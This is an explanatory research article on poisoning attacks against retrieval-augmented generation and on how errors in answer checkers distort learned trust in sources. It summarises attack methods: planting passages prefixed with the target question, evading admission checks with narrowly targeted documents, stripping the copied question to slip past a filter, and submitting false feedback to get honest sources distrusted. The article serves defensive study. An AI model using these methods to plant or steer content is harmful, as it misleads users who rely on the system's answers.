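# Learning which sources to trust from an unreliable answer checker: how verifier errors affect defences of retrieval systems

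## Poisoned retrieval, answer checking and learned trust

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of documents for those that look most relevant to a question, and a language model then writes an answer from them. Developers use RAG because a model's training data ends at some date and a model working from memory alone sometimes invents facts. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) names Bing Search, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity among the products that rely on it.

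Suppose someone asks such a system "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" A component called the retriever converts the question into an embedding, a long list of numbers built so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The documents in the collection already have embeddings, and the retriever picks the k documents whose embeddings are closest to the question's (k is often five or ten). The system then pastes these documents into the model's prompt together with the question. If they are news reports that name Sam Altman, the model will most likely answer "Sam Altman". The system doesn't check whether the documents are true at any step.

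An attacker who can add text to the collection can therefore change the answer without modifying the model. Editing a wiki page or posting on a site that the system crawls may be enough. A poisoned document is one that an attacker has planted or altered so that the system gives an answer of the attacker's choosing. It works only if the retriever picks it for the target question and the model follows it once it is in the prompt. Zou and colleagues handled these two conditions separately. They had GPT-4 write a short passage supporting the false answer (in their example, that Tim Cook had joined OpenAI as its CEO), and they put the target question in front of the passage so that the document would closely match the question.

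With five such passages per target question in a collection of 2.68 million texts, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of 100 target questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of questions that people typed into Google. Both halves of the passage contributed, since the question alone, planted five times, worked for only 3% of targets, and the false passage without the question worked for 69%. The system also fetched exactly five documents per question, which helped the attack because five planted passages could fill nearly the whole context.

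Those results date from February 2024 and come from models such as GPT-4 and PaLM 2. Newer attacks use a single document per target question. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a text that presents the true answer as outdated. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) build a longer story around the same idea, with fabricated events and a list of authorities that supposedly endorse the false answer. They report success rates between 61% and 91% against four small open models. Their collections were also small. For Natural Questions, the planted documents competed with fewer than 130 genuine passages, compared with millions in Zou and colleagues' experiments. A single planted document may well be less effective in a collection of realistic size.

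### Three places to defend

A defender can act when a document enters the collection, when the system retrieves documents for a question, or after the system has answered. Surveys often use more stages. For example, *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) separates retrieval, reranking, generation and traceback. Three stages are useful here because the defender has more information at each one. When a document enters the collection, the defender has only that document and the rest of the collection. At retrieval the defender also has the question, and afterwards an answer that somebody can check.

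Researchers have done little work on screening documents before they enter the collection, though this seems the natural place to start, since poison that never enters can do no harm. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count 42 attack papers, out of 64, in which the attacker begins by planting content, but only 4 defence papers, out of 56, that work mainly on the stored collection. Two of those four trace bad answers back to stored passages rather than screen new documents.

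Pathak and Sharma (2026) argue in *Coverage Is Not Containment* that screening documents at admission cannot be sufficient. They start from an existing check for "hubs", documents whose embeddings make them come up for many unrelated questions. The check compares each new document with a set of sample questions and rejects it if it would come up for too many of them. Their attacker avoids rejection by planting ten documents that each come up for one target question and very little else. In a collection of 100,000 documents, the ten took an average of 9.9 of the top ten places. When Pathak and Sharma ran the attack through a complete RAG system, the model repeated the planted claim for 88% of targets.

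Checking whole batches of new documents catches the crude version of this attack, in which the ten documents are nearly identical. It runs into trouble once the attacker varies them. An honest user who uploads ten papers on an obscure subject also adds a cluster of similar documents to a part of the collection where there was little before. Pathak and Sharma put the difficulty as an inequality. Let A be the distribution of attack batches and B the distribution of honest batches on a single topic. For any check that uses only the incoming documents and the sample questions,

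$$\text{share of attacks caught} - \text{share of honest batches flagged} \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}(A,B).$$

TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 when the two distributions are the same and 1 when they don't overlap. If an attacker can bring this distance close to 0, a check that catches most attacks must also flag most honest uploads.

The inequality nearly restates the definition of the distance, so the argument depends on whether the distance is small. To measure that, Pathak and Sharma trained a classifier on thousands of batches. With a threshold that flagged 1% of honest traffic, it caught 4.2% of attacks. A different detector, which ran at retrieval time and had access to the questions people were asking, caught all of them at the same false-positive rate. It used the fact that many different questions lead to an honest batch on a niche subject, while hardly any question except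 the target leads to the planted one.

The 4.2% figure comes from a comparison with honest batches that Pathak and Sharma placed in the same thinly covered regions as the attack. Against honest batches in their natural positions, including those on niche topics, the same classifier separated honest from malicious perfectly. The limit therefore applies to the extent that real users upload material that lands in thinly covered regions, and a collection that rarely receives any would lose less from a strict check. The inequality also leaves out checks on who is uploading. Pathak and Sharma acknowledge that the demand signal has weaknesses too, since an attacker can plant documents slowly or send fake questions to simulate interest.

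Defences that run at retrieval can use the question. Some filter out fetched documents that look suspicious. Others have the model answer from each document separately and combine the answers, which works when poisoned documents are a minority but fails when an attacker controls all ten that are retrieved. The filters may be weaker than their published results suggest. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) re-implemented RAGuard, a filter that scores a document's wording and its similarity to the question. It missed 19% of the original PoisonedRAG passages. They then deleted only the copy of the question at the front of each passage. The retriever still fetched 93% of the passages for their target questions, but the filter now missed 76%. Much of its earlier success had depended on the copied question, a feature of the attack that everyone was testing against.

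A defence that acts after the system has answered cannot protect a user who has already read a false answer, but it can use whether the answer turned out right or wrong and which documents were behind it. Some systems use this information only to find and delete the passages responsible for a false answer. Others keep a lasting score for each document or source and apply it in later retrievals.

### The feedback loop

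A defence that learns trust in this way has four steps: answer, verdict, blame and trust update. The system answers a question from the documents it fetched. A check labels the answer right or wrong. A blame rule then uses that verdict to label the documents or their sources, where a source is the site, author or account that a document comes from. Finally, the system raises or lowers a trust score, a number that affects how readily it uses that document or source in future.

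Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe almost exactly this sequence. Users report answers, or a fact-checking system flags them. A tracing method finds the documents that contributed, and each of these receives positive or negative feedback. From the feedback the system computes a trust score τ between 0 and 1 for every document, and it ranks documents for the next question by

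$$r = \alpha\,\tau + (1-\alpha)\,s,$$

where s is the document's similarity to the question and α sets how much trust counts against relevance. The k documents with the highest r go into the prompt.

The verdict comes from a verifier, any check that labels an answer or a document good or bad. One common kind is the LLM judge, a language model prompted to give a verdict. Judges differ in what information they are given. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compares judges that receive an output and a list of defects to look for with judges that also receive the material the output must be consistent with.

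An entailment check uses a model trained specifically to classify whether one text supports another, contradicts it or has no bearing on it. The evaluation agent in *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) applies such a model to the fetched text before the system answers, and combines the result with a poison detector and a measure of consistency between documents. This assesses the documents directly, without first having to judge an answer. If an entailment check only compares an answer with its source documents, it will accept an answer that faithfully repeats a poisoned document.

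An agreement check compares independently obtained results. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) uses a simple version in its study of language-model agents with search tools. The test environment draws two results for the same query and divides the number of distinct words they share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. If the ratio is at least 0.5, the result goes through. Otherwise, the agent receives a message that there were no results. Two genuine results can fail this test if they are worded differently.

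The user report is the oldest of the four ideas and the only one in which a person judges the answer. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) proposes a feedback button that sends the question and the wrong answer to a system that searches for the texts responsible. Li and Chen would also accept indirect signals, such as clicks and the time a reader spends on an answer, which are easier to collect but presumably weaker evidence of whether the answer was true.

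All of these can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a correct answer that the verifier marks wrong, and the false-alarm rate f is the share of correct answers marked wrong. A miss is a wrong answer that the verifier marks correct, and the miss rate m is the share of wrong answers marked correct. A weak verifier makes either error often. How many of the answers marked wrong really are wrong depends on both rates and on the share of all answers that are wrong.

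When the checker misses a false answer, the poisoned document behind it loses no trust, and may even gain some if the system credits the documents behind answers marked correct. When the checker raises a false alarm about a correct answer, the system lowers its trust in documents that were not at fault. This can also happen when the verdict is right. If the system retrieved four clean documents and one poisoned one, and the answer was false, a crude rule will mark down all five.

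### What false distrust costs

False distrust is a low trust score that an honest source receives because of errors in checking or in assigning blame. *When Tools Lie* (2026), a study of mathematical agents whose tools sometimes return corrupted values, uses the term more narrowly. Its false-distrust rate is how often an agent flags a valid tool output during verification. That kind of mistake affects only one problem, whereas a trust score carries the mistake over to later questions, including unrelated ones.

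An example with invented numbers shows the effect under Li and Chen's ranking rule. With α at 0.5, an honest document with similarity 0.9 and trust 0.8 scores 0.85, and a poisoned rival with similarity 0.8 and a neutral trust of 0.5 scores 0.65. If a few false alarms lower the honest document's trust to 0.3, its score drops to 0.60 and the poisoned document ranks above it, although the text of both is unchanged. If the prompt has room for only one of them, the model never receives the correct evidence. If the trust score applied to a whole site, the site's other pages would drop in the ranking as well. Recovery may also be slow, because a document that the system no longer retrieves can't gain trust from later correct answers.

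Less is known about how often defences remove clean documents than about how often they catch poisoned ones. Of the 21 published evaluations of defences against poisoned retrieval that Kumar and Sahaym reviewed, 12 report no false-positive rate (here, the share of clean documents that a defence removes) at the threshold the defence would use in practice. In their own tests, a filter that drops documents that contradict one another removed an average of 42% of the clean documents across four collections. The exact figure may not hold elsewhere, because they used only 40 test questions per collection and their own re-implementation of the filter, but it is far above the 1% that Pathak and Sharma allowed their detectors.

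An attacker may want this outcome for its own sake. Kumar and Sahaym say defenders should expect attackers to try to get harmless documents blocked or honest sources marked down. Their attacker can also use the system as an ordinary user, and so could report correct answers as false if the system has a feedback button. If the verifier is automatic, the attacker could instead plant documents that contradict an honest source, so that an agreement or entailment check flags correct answers as false. So far, Kumar and Sahaym have examined corrupted feedback only by simulating their reputation ledger with a set fraction of wrong verdicts.

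## How a wrong verdict becomes distrust of an honest source

Suppose a system uses the simplest blame rule, in which every source with a document in the prompt gets a bad verdict when the checker rejects the answer and a good verdict when it accepts it. Trust in a source then depends on r, the share of its verdicts that are bad. (This r is not the ranking score r in Li and Chen's rule.) The following calculation of r for an honest source uses made-up numbers for illustration, except where the text names a study beside them.

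### The rate of bad verdicts

Let u be the share of wrong answers among all the answers that use a source. Even an honest source has a u above zero, because the model sometimes misreads a correct document and because other documents in the same prompt can mislead it. Bad verdicts arise in two ways. A share 1 − u of the answers is correct, and the checker rejects a fraction f of those by mistake. The remaining share u is wrong, and the checker rejects all of these except the fraction m that it misses. Together,

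$$r = (1-u)f + u(1-m) = f + (1-m-f)\,u.$$

Suppose a checker has f = 0.10 and m = 0.20, and an honest source has u = 0.05. Of 1,000 answers that use the source, 950 are correct and 50 are wrong. The checker rejects 95 of the correct answers and 40 of the wrong ones, giving 135 bad verdicts and r = 0.135. About 70% of these bad verdicts (95 of 135) are false alarms, even though the checker accepts 90% of correct answers, because correct answers far outnumber wrong ones.

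For a source that plants poison and has u = 0.60, the same checker rejects 40 of 400 correct answers and 480 of 600 wrong ones. The rejection rate is r = 0.52, and only 8% of the rejections are false alarms.

The system can still tell these two sources apart. With a perfect checker, however, r would equal u, and the rates would be 0.05 and 0.60. The imperfect checker multiplies the gap between them by 1 − m − f = 0.7, reducing it from 0.55 to 0.385. It also raises the minimum rate to f, since even a source whose answers are all correct receives bad verdicts at that rate.

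A floor that all sources share doesn't change their order, but it matters if the system compares each source with a fixed limit. A rule that blocks sources with more than 10% bad verdicts would allow the honest source under a perfect checker but block it under this one. The smaller gap matters when the system ranks documents by both trust and relevance. If the trust score is 1 − r and has the same weight as similarity to the question, a poisoned document needs a similarity lead of 0.55 to outrank the honest one under a perfect checker, but only 0.385 under this one.

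Statisticians call the factor 1 − m − f Youden's index, or J. It also appears in research on training language models with automatically checked rewards, where the model writes several answers to a problem, a checker marks each one, and training makes the accepted answers more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive the same straight-line relation between true and observed rewards, expressed in terms of acceptances instead of rejections.

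Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) work out in *Rate or Fate?* how J affects training when the checker's errors are random. If J is above zero, the model still improves, though more slowly as J shrinks. At zero it stops learning, and below zero it gets worse. They found the same boundary in experiments on Python problems where they deliberately flipped the checker's marks. In the source calculation, J = 0 means every source has the same rate of bad verdicts (with f = 0.4 and m = 0.6, the rate is 0.4 for all of them), and a negative J means honest sources look worse than poisoning ones.

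### What more feedback can do

With few verdicts, chance matters a good deal. The observed share of bad verdicts varies around r with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{r(1-r)/n}$$

after n answers, if the errors are independent. For the honest source this is about 0.08 after 20 answers and 0.01 after 1,000.

A less accurate checker takes longer to distinguish a poisoner from an honest source, because the gap between their measured error rates is smaller. If a careful poisoner is wrong 15% of the time and the honest source 5%, a perfect checker needs about 160 answers per source before the gap is three times its standard deviation. A checker with f = 0.10 and m = 0.20 needs about 510, and one with f = 0.30 and m = 0.40 needs about 4,400.

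Feedback removes the scatter, with a trade-off, but it doesn't change r. After a million answers, the honest source's r is still 0.135, and 70% of its bad verdicts are still false alarms. A system that knew f and m could solve the equation for u, but measuring those two rates is a separate problem.

### Putting real checkers into the formula

Error rates of 10% and 20% are not unusually high. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of checkers used in model training and reports measured error rates for several checkers. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used for the same task rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical solutions, rejected 39.2% of correct answers and accepted 2.0%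 of wrong ones, though the wrong answers in its test sets were artificial corruptions.

The table puts these rates into the formula for the same two imaginary sources. The last three columns are calculations for illustration and do not appear in the survey.

| Checker | f | m | 1 − m − f | r, honest source (u = 0.05) | r, poisoning source (u = 0.60) | False alarms among the honest source's bad verdicts |
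|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up example | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.135 | 0.52 | 70% |
| Rule-based, MATH-500 | 0.104 | 0 | 0.896 | 0.149 | 0.64 | 66% |
| Language model, MATH-500 | 0.162 | 0.336 | 0.502 | 0.187 | 0.46 | 82% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 0.392 | 0.020 | 0.588 | 0.421 | 0.74 | 88% |

AceMath-7B-RM separates the two sources better than the language model does (a gap of 0.32 against 0.28), but it gives a bad verdict to 42% of the honest source's answers. It would therefore do reasonably well in a system that ranks sources against each other, but badly in one that blocks them at a fixed limit.

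The measured rates come from mathematics, where a checker can often compare the answer with a known solution. A retrieval system normally has no answer key, so these rates are more likely to overstate than understate how well a checker would judge its answers.

### Sharing the blame

For an honest source, u depends partly on which other documents the system retrieves with it. Suppose the system retrieves an honest source beside poisoned documents in 40% of its queries, and the answer is wrong 90% of the time in those queries and 5% of the time in the rest. The 40% is invented, and the 90% is somewhat below the success rate that Zou and colleagues reported. Then

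$$u = 0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.05 = 0.39,$$

and with f = 0.10 and m = 0.20 the source's rate of bad verdicts is r = 0.373. That is nearly three times the 0.135 it would have without the poison, and its own pages haven't changed.

A better checker doesn't help here, and a perfect one would give the source a slightly worse r = u = 0.39. The imperfect checker misses some wrong answers, and once u exceeds f/(f + m), here one third, those misses lower r by more than the false alarms raise it. Of the 373 answers per 1,000 that the imperfect checker marks wrong, 288 come from queries with poison and really were wrong. The checker marked those answers correctly, but the blame rule then counted them against the honest source.

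A source that plants poison for 40% of the questions it serves and publishes accurate pages for the other 60% also has a u of 0.39 on the same assumptions. Any checker that makes the same errors for both sources will give them identical rates of bad verdicts, so no amount of feedback will distinguish them by that rate. The system needs further information, such as which document the false answer came from. Methods for tracing an answer to its documents try to supply this.

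The attacker has some control over the 40% because they choose the target questions. A well-known source on a subject is likely to come up for most questions on it, so an attacker who targets that subject will cause the source to appear in many wrong answers, even without meaning to. The attacker can also spread the poison over throwaway accounts. Suppose the honest source appears in 1,000 queries, 400 of them poisoned, and the attacker uses 20 accounts that each appear in 20 of the 400. Each account then gets about 15 bad verdicts, and the honest source gets 373. A system that deducts a fixed amount of trust for every bad verdict, and never adds any, would deduct about 25 times as much from the honest source as from any of the attacker's accounts. Dividing by the number of answers restores the right order (0.73 for each account, 0.373 for the honest source), but the system then has to judge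 each account on only 20 answers.

### Errors that follow the source

The calculation has so far used the same f and m for every source, which assumes that the checker's errors are random. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines an error as random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and as systematic if it also depends on something else about the question or the answer, such as a keyword or a format. Cai and colleagues explicitly assume constant rates, but add that real checkers can violate this assumption because certain phrases make a wrong answer more likely to pass.

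Suppose a judge rejects 40% of one honest source's correct answers because the source reports events that are newer than the judge's training data. With m still at 0.20 and u at 0.05,

$$r = 0.40 + 0.40 \times 0.05 = 0.42.$$

A system that assumes the usual error rates would estimate from this that the source's answers are wrong 46% of the time. After 20 answers the standard deviation of that estimate is 0.11, so a cautious system might still reserve judgement. After 1,000 it is under 0.02, and the system can be almost certain of a false conclusion. More data makes this kind of mistake worse, because a system that weighs its evidence properly will act on the mistake with more confidence.

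*RealFactBench* (2025) provides some evidence of this weakness. GPT-4o's fact-checking accuracy fell from 70.07% on material from before 2024 to 48.74% on material from after 2025. Accuracy counts both false alarms and misses, so the drop doesn't directly give a value of f, and GPT-4o is now an old model. A newer judge starts to have trouble at a later date, but news sources will keep publishing after that date.

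Giving the judge the right answer may not be enough either. According to *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), LLM judges often fail to follow a reference answer when it conflicts with what they learned in training. The experiments created these conflicts by swapping the reference, but much the same conflict arises when a genuine news report contradicts a judge's older knowledge.

Difficulty can have the same effect as novelty. In one of the results that Gupta and Joshi collect, a checker without reference answers rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. With such a checker, a specialist source that the system retrieves mostly for hard questions would seem far less reliable than a site of simple facts, even if neither contained any errors.

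#### A measured case: capitals of former states

Yue and Vance (2026) give the most detailed measurement of a systematic error in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. They used judges to train small language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". The judges saw only the question and the answer, and returned a probability that the answer was correct. The judges accepted many wrong answers at the usual threshold of 0.5, so Yue and Vance raised it. In the strictest setting, a judge accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers.

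They then tested questions about the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones. In the strictest setting, four judges accepted 13% to 45% of the right answers about former states, compared with 54% to 92% for present-day states. A judge could reject an answer it rated as very likely to be right. One gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 of being the capital of the Roman Republic but rejected it because the threshold was above 0.98.

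A source whose answers are all correct has r = f, so these figures are also its rates of bad verdicts. An error-free website about former states would receive bad verdicts on 55% to 87% of its answers, and an error-free website about present-day states on 8% to 46%. The first website would usually have a worse record than the poisoning source in the earlier example, although the comparison is a little unfair because a judge this strict would also reject more of the poisoning source's answers.

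Few people would set a judge that strictly. At a milder threshold, where a judge accepts as many answers as the answer key does, the results varied by judge. After training with two of the four judges, Llama-3.1-8B refused 38% and 42% of the questions about former-state capitals that it could answer before. With the other two, it refused 3% and 7%, and with random rejections at the same overall rate, 4% to 5%. These figures measure the trained model's refusals rather than the judge's verdicts, and a model generalises from its training in ways that a simple trust score doesn't. But a site-wide score applies a verdict on one page to all the others, so it could plausibly turn a judge's doubt about one subject into distrust of everything the site publishes.

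Taking a majority vote of several judges did not solve the problem, because a vote cancels only the errors that judges make independently, and these judges tended to reject the same right answers. On the PopQA question set, when one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. With a majority vote of five judges at the strict setting, the trained models still lost the right answer for 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had previously got right.

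The usual statistics also did not show the loss. Models trained with the strict judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, and models that abstained equally often after training with random rejections refused 26.6. The two groups differed in which known answers they refused. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a similar effect with programming tests that accept faulty code. Performance on new problems stayed within the margin the study had set in advance as harmless, yet nearly half of the undeserved reward went to real bugs, concentrated on tasks that could be identified beforehand by inspecting the tests.

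An operator who checks only a judge's overall accuracy could easily miss that the judge often rejects correct answers from one source. If the source with the 40% false-alarm rate supplies 1% of all correct answers and the judge's false-alarm rate is 10% everywhere else, the overall false-alarm rate is 10.3%.

#### Misses that favour the poison

Misses can also be systematic, which benefits an attacker. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), an entailment verifier passed 115 wrong answers in a test without the system's retrieval defence, and 110 of them cited a planted passage. The verifier's average confidence was higher for these 110 (0.74) than for correct answers (0.64), because the planted passages did support the false answers.

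If the miss rate for a poisoning source is 0.80 instead of 0.20, its rate of bad verdicts in the running example drops from 0.52 to 0.16. The honest source with the recent news has a rate of 0.42, so it now looks worse than the poisoner, even though the judge has a positive J for each source taken separately (0.4 for the honest one and 0.1 for the poisoner). Any positive J eventually leads to the right outcome when the judge's error rates are the same for every source, but not necessarily when they differ between the sources being compared.

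Systematic false alarms can do little lasting harm in model training, but the reason probably doesn't apply to sources. Egashira and colleagues built a checker that rejected correct arithmetic answers written in a certain format. Training slowed at first, then the model dropped the format and ended up about as accurate as with a perfect checker. An honest publisher can't adapt like this because it usually never sees the verdicts, and a news site can't avoid reporting news. The attacker is the party most likely to study the judge and adjust its writing.

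### A guarantee that needs unbiased feedback

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) describe the contrast between random and systematic error mathematically in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*. In their setting, a learner chooses an action at each of T steps and receives feedback in words, but does not observe the reward. Their algorithm, HELiX, keeps a set of hypotheses about how the environment works. A "hypothesis verifier", which can be a language model, scores how well each hypothesis fits the feedback, and HELiX discards those that fit badly.

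They measure success by regret, which at each step is the reward of the best available action minus the expected reward of the action taken. Total regret is the sum over all T steps. If each action were a choice of which source to rely on, and a correct answer were worth one point, total regret would be the expected number of correct answers lost by not always choosing the best source.

Xu and colleagues prove that HELiX's regret over T steps grows no faster than about T^(3/4), ignoring factors for the difficulty of the problem. The average regret per step therefore shrinks at least about as fast as 1/T^(1/4) and approaches zero.

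The proof assumes that feedback is unbiased, meaning that on average the true hypothesis fits it at least as well as any other, so the verifier can still misjudge individual answers. The false alarms in the first example don't violate the assumption if the learner knows f and m, because "wrong 5% of the time" then fits the verdicts on the source best. If the verifier rejects 40% of the source's correct answers but the learner still assumes 10%, "wrong 46% of the time" fits better, which violates the proof's assumption.

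An appendix relaxes the assumption by letting the true hypothesis fit worse than the best one by up to Δ on average. The bound then gains a term that grows in proportion to T, at order √Δ per step, so its contribution to the average loss does not shrink with time. Leaving out all constants, the original term comes to 0.10 per step after 10,000 steps and 0.03 after a million, while a Δ of 0.01 contributes 0.10 at both points. Because of the square root, a small Δ can add a much larger loss per step, and reducing Δ to a quarter only halves the term. A separate error of up to δ in the rewards that the learner derives from each hypothesis adds at most 2δ per step, which also does not shrink with time.

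These are upper bounds, so they show that bias weakens the guarantee, not that a learner must lose this much. The result also applies to source trust only by analogy, because the theorem's verifier compares hypotheses with feedback, whereas a retrieval system's checker compares answers with the truth. The analogy agrees with the arithmetic, where no number of verdicts corrected the false conclusion about the news source. To discover the bias, an operator would need evidence from outside the loop, such as a sample of that source's rejected answers checked by a person.

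## What the checker can see: judges without sources and checks against poisoned sources

A judge's false-alarm rate f and miss rate m depend heavily on what the judge is given, not just on the model behind it. A judge given only the question and the answer can't detect that the answer contradicts the documents the system retrieved. Adding the documents makes this possible, but the judge then relies on text that an attacker may have written.

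### A judge without the source

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* measures the difference on seven public datasets. Its "blind" and "informed" judges are the same model with the same prompt and settings, but only the informed one receives the source material, such as the retrieved passages or a news article. The main judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which assessed each item three times. The researchers repeated parts of the work with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, a much more expensive model.

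One of their examples comes from RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked the errors in answers written by retrieval systems. A user asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and the system replied that it could not tell from its passages, although one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. The blind judge found nothing wrong in three runs, presumably because the answer was fluent and suitably cautious. The informed judge flagged the answer and quoted the range.

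The test closest to a RAG feedback loop used HaluEval QA, where each question comes with a correct answer, a hallucinated answer and a short text with the relevant knowledge. On 500 pairs of answers, a judge given the question and the answer flagged 54% of the correct answers and caught about 83% of the false ones. The table compares this with three other setups. Some of the miss rates were calculated from the reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of false answers caught and the share of correct answers accepted. For illustration, the last two columns apply the formula for the rate of bad verdicts to the same two imaginary sources as before, an honest one that is wrong 5% of the time and a poisoning one that is wrong 60% of the time.

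| What the judge saw | f | m | 1 − m − f | Bad verdicts, honest source | Bad verdicts, poisoning source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Answer only | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Question, answer and knowledge | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Question, answer and reference answer | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.55 |

The judge in the first row would give an honest source bad verdicts on more than half of its answers, and about 93% of those verdicts would be false alarms. The source would still look better than the poisoner, but the gap would be 0.16, compared with 0.39 when the same judge is given the knowledge.

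Removing the question made the blind judge considerably better, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. They suspect that the question leads the judge to generate its own answer and then treat it as correct. If so, sources that report recent events would again be at particular risk. The experiment can't confirm this explanation because the prompts for the two setups also differed in wording. Hiding the question isn't a practical remedy either, because a true statement can still be the wrong answer to the user's question.

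The reference answer gave the best results, but a system that already had one for every question wouldn't need to retrieve anything. Part of the reference answer's advantage is automatic, since the correct answers in this dataset repeat it.

Other datasets show a similar pattern. On 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection in which people labelled whether a document supports a claim, showing the judge the document reduced false alarms on supported claims from 43% to 15%. A more expensive judge did not make up for a missing document. The three judges' list prices differ by a factor of 10 to 17, but their balanced accuracies were all between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document, where 0.5 is chance, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The benefit was small on HaluEval's dialogues and long-document summaries, where balanced accuracy rose by only 0.025 and 0.011 respectively.

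The document also has to be the right one. When the researchers gave the judge a source from a different RAGTruth question, it made 20.9 false complaints per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 with no source and 7.5 with the correct source. Adding ten irrelevant documents to the correct one did much less harm, lowering the share of errors the judge found by about five percentage points. So a retriever that fetches some irrelevant text shouldn't make such a judge much less accurate, but one that misses the relevant document may cause many false complaints against the documents it did fetch.

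### Acting on the judge's complaints

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* also tests what happens when a system acts on the verdicts. In these experiments, the system uses the feedback to revise answers, not to update a trust score for any document or source, so the results apply to source trust only by analogy.

In each round, a model answered, the judge listed the defects it saw, and the same model revised its answer. The researchers then scored the revision automatically, without a judge, against a known answer or a list of requirements. The small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote and revised answers to 300 HaluEval questions and 300 arithmetic word problems from GSM8K. The blind judge saw the question and the answer on HaluEval, but only the worked solution, without the problem, on GSM8K. A third dataset, IFEval, tests whether a response obeys instructions that a program can check, such as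 a word limit. There the blind judge saw only the response.

Two controls were important. In one, the model received an instruction to revise but no complaints. In the other, a "certificate" taken from the answer key replaced the judge. On HaluEval and GSM8K, this certificate showed only that an answer was wrong.

| After one round of feedback | HaluEval QA, answers correct | GSM8K, solutions correct | IFEval, requirements met |
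|---|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 77% | 88% | 84% |
| Blind judge | 73% | 85% | 70% |
| Informed judge | 78% | 86% | 88% |
| "Revise", with no complaints | 74% | 69% | 87% |
| Certificate | 81% | 91% | 90% |

On HaluEval, feedback from the blind judge lowered accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, with an interval from 0.7 to 7.0. But the bare instruction to revise lowered it by 3.0 points, so most of the loss may come from asking a small model to reconsider. On GSM8K, the blind judge's feedback also reduced accuracy by 3.7 points, with an interval that reaches zero, while the bare instruction did far more damage and made 69 of 265 correct solutions wrong. The clearest evidence against the blind judge's complaints therefore comes from IFEval, where its feedback did much worse than the bare instruction.

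Most of the complaints on GSM8K were nonetheless wrong. Precision, the share of complaints that point to a real defect, was 0.139 for the blind judge and 0.199 for the informed one. About 35 of the 300 solutions were wrong at the start, so random complaints would have had a precision of about 0.12. A trust system that acted on these complaints would have marked down sources for correct answers 80% to 86% of the time. Seeing the problem statement barely helped, which suggests that this judge wasn't good at checking arithmetic.

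The certificate improved accuracy by 4.7 points on HaluEval and 3.0 on GSM8K. It turned no correct answer into a wrong one on either dataset because, by construction, it never flags a correct answer. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Gemini as the informed judge, its feedback improved accuracy by 15.7 points on HaluEval and 5.7 on GSM8K, more than the certificate did, probably because the feedback also identified what was wrong. As a blind judge, Haiku still lowered accuracy on all three datasets.

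The researchers ran several rounds of feedback only on IFEval, with 300 responses. The share of requirements met fell from 85.1% to 73.1% after the first round of blind feedback, then to 70.6% and 68.3%. With the informed judge it rose by 4.8, 2.5 and 0.2 points. These repeated rounds are the part of the study most like a trust loop, because each round starts from the damage done by the last one. The blind judge had an unusually hard task in these rounds, since it didn't see the instructions at all. But in a separate run the judge saw the user's request with only the checkable requirements removed, and one round of its feedback still lowered the score by 8.0 points.

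When the model acted only on the blind judge's most severe complaint, its loss on IFEval shrank from 10.1 points to 3.8. A trust system could similarly update only on the most serious verdicts, but it would then learn more slowly about real poisoners.

Of the 81 detailed predictions that the study's researchers wrote down in advance and tested, 32 met their numerical thresholds. The predictions that held included the gap between blind and informed judges and the harm from blind feedback on IFEval.

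### Checking the answer against its citations

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge*, a master's thesis from November 2026, tests an entailment check on questions about UK building regulations. LightRAG, the system under attack, retrieves passages in the usual way and also builds a graph of entities and relations from the documents. It adds descriptions from this graph to the prompt alongside the passages.

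Suppose the regulations require a certain escape stair to be at least 800 mm wide, but a planted passage gives 900 mm, and the system answers "The stair must be at least 900 mm wide". The check works as follows.

1. It splits the answer into sentences and collects the text that the answer cites as evidence.
2. It gives each sentence to the entailment model together with a piece of evidence. The model classifies the pair as entailment (the evidence supports the sentence), contradiction or neutral (the evidence settles nothing), and attaches a confidence.
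3. It combines the results for each sentence. If some evidence supports the sentence and some contradicts it, the verdict is "conflict".
4. It lets the answer through if the evidence supports the sentences and nothing contradicts them. Otherwise it withholds the answer and advises the user to consult the original text.

If the answer cites the planted passage, the sentence about 900 mm passes, because the passage does support it.

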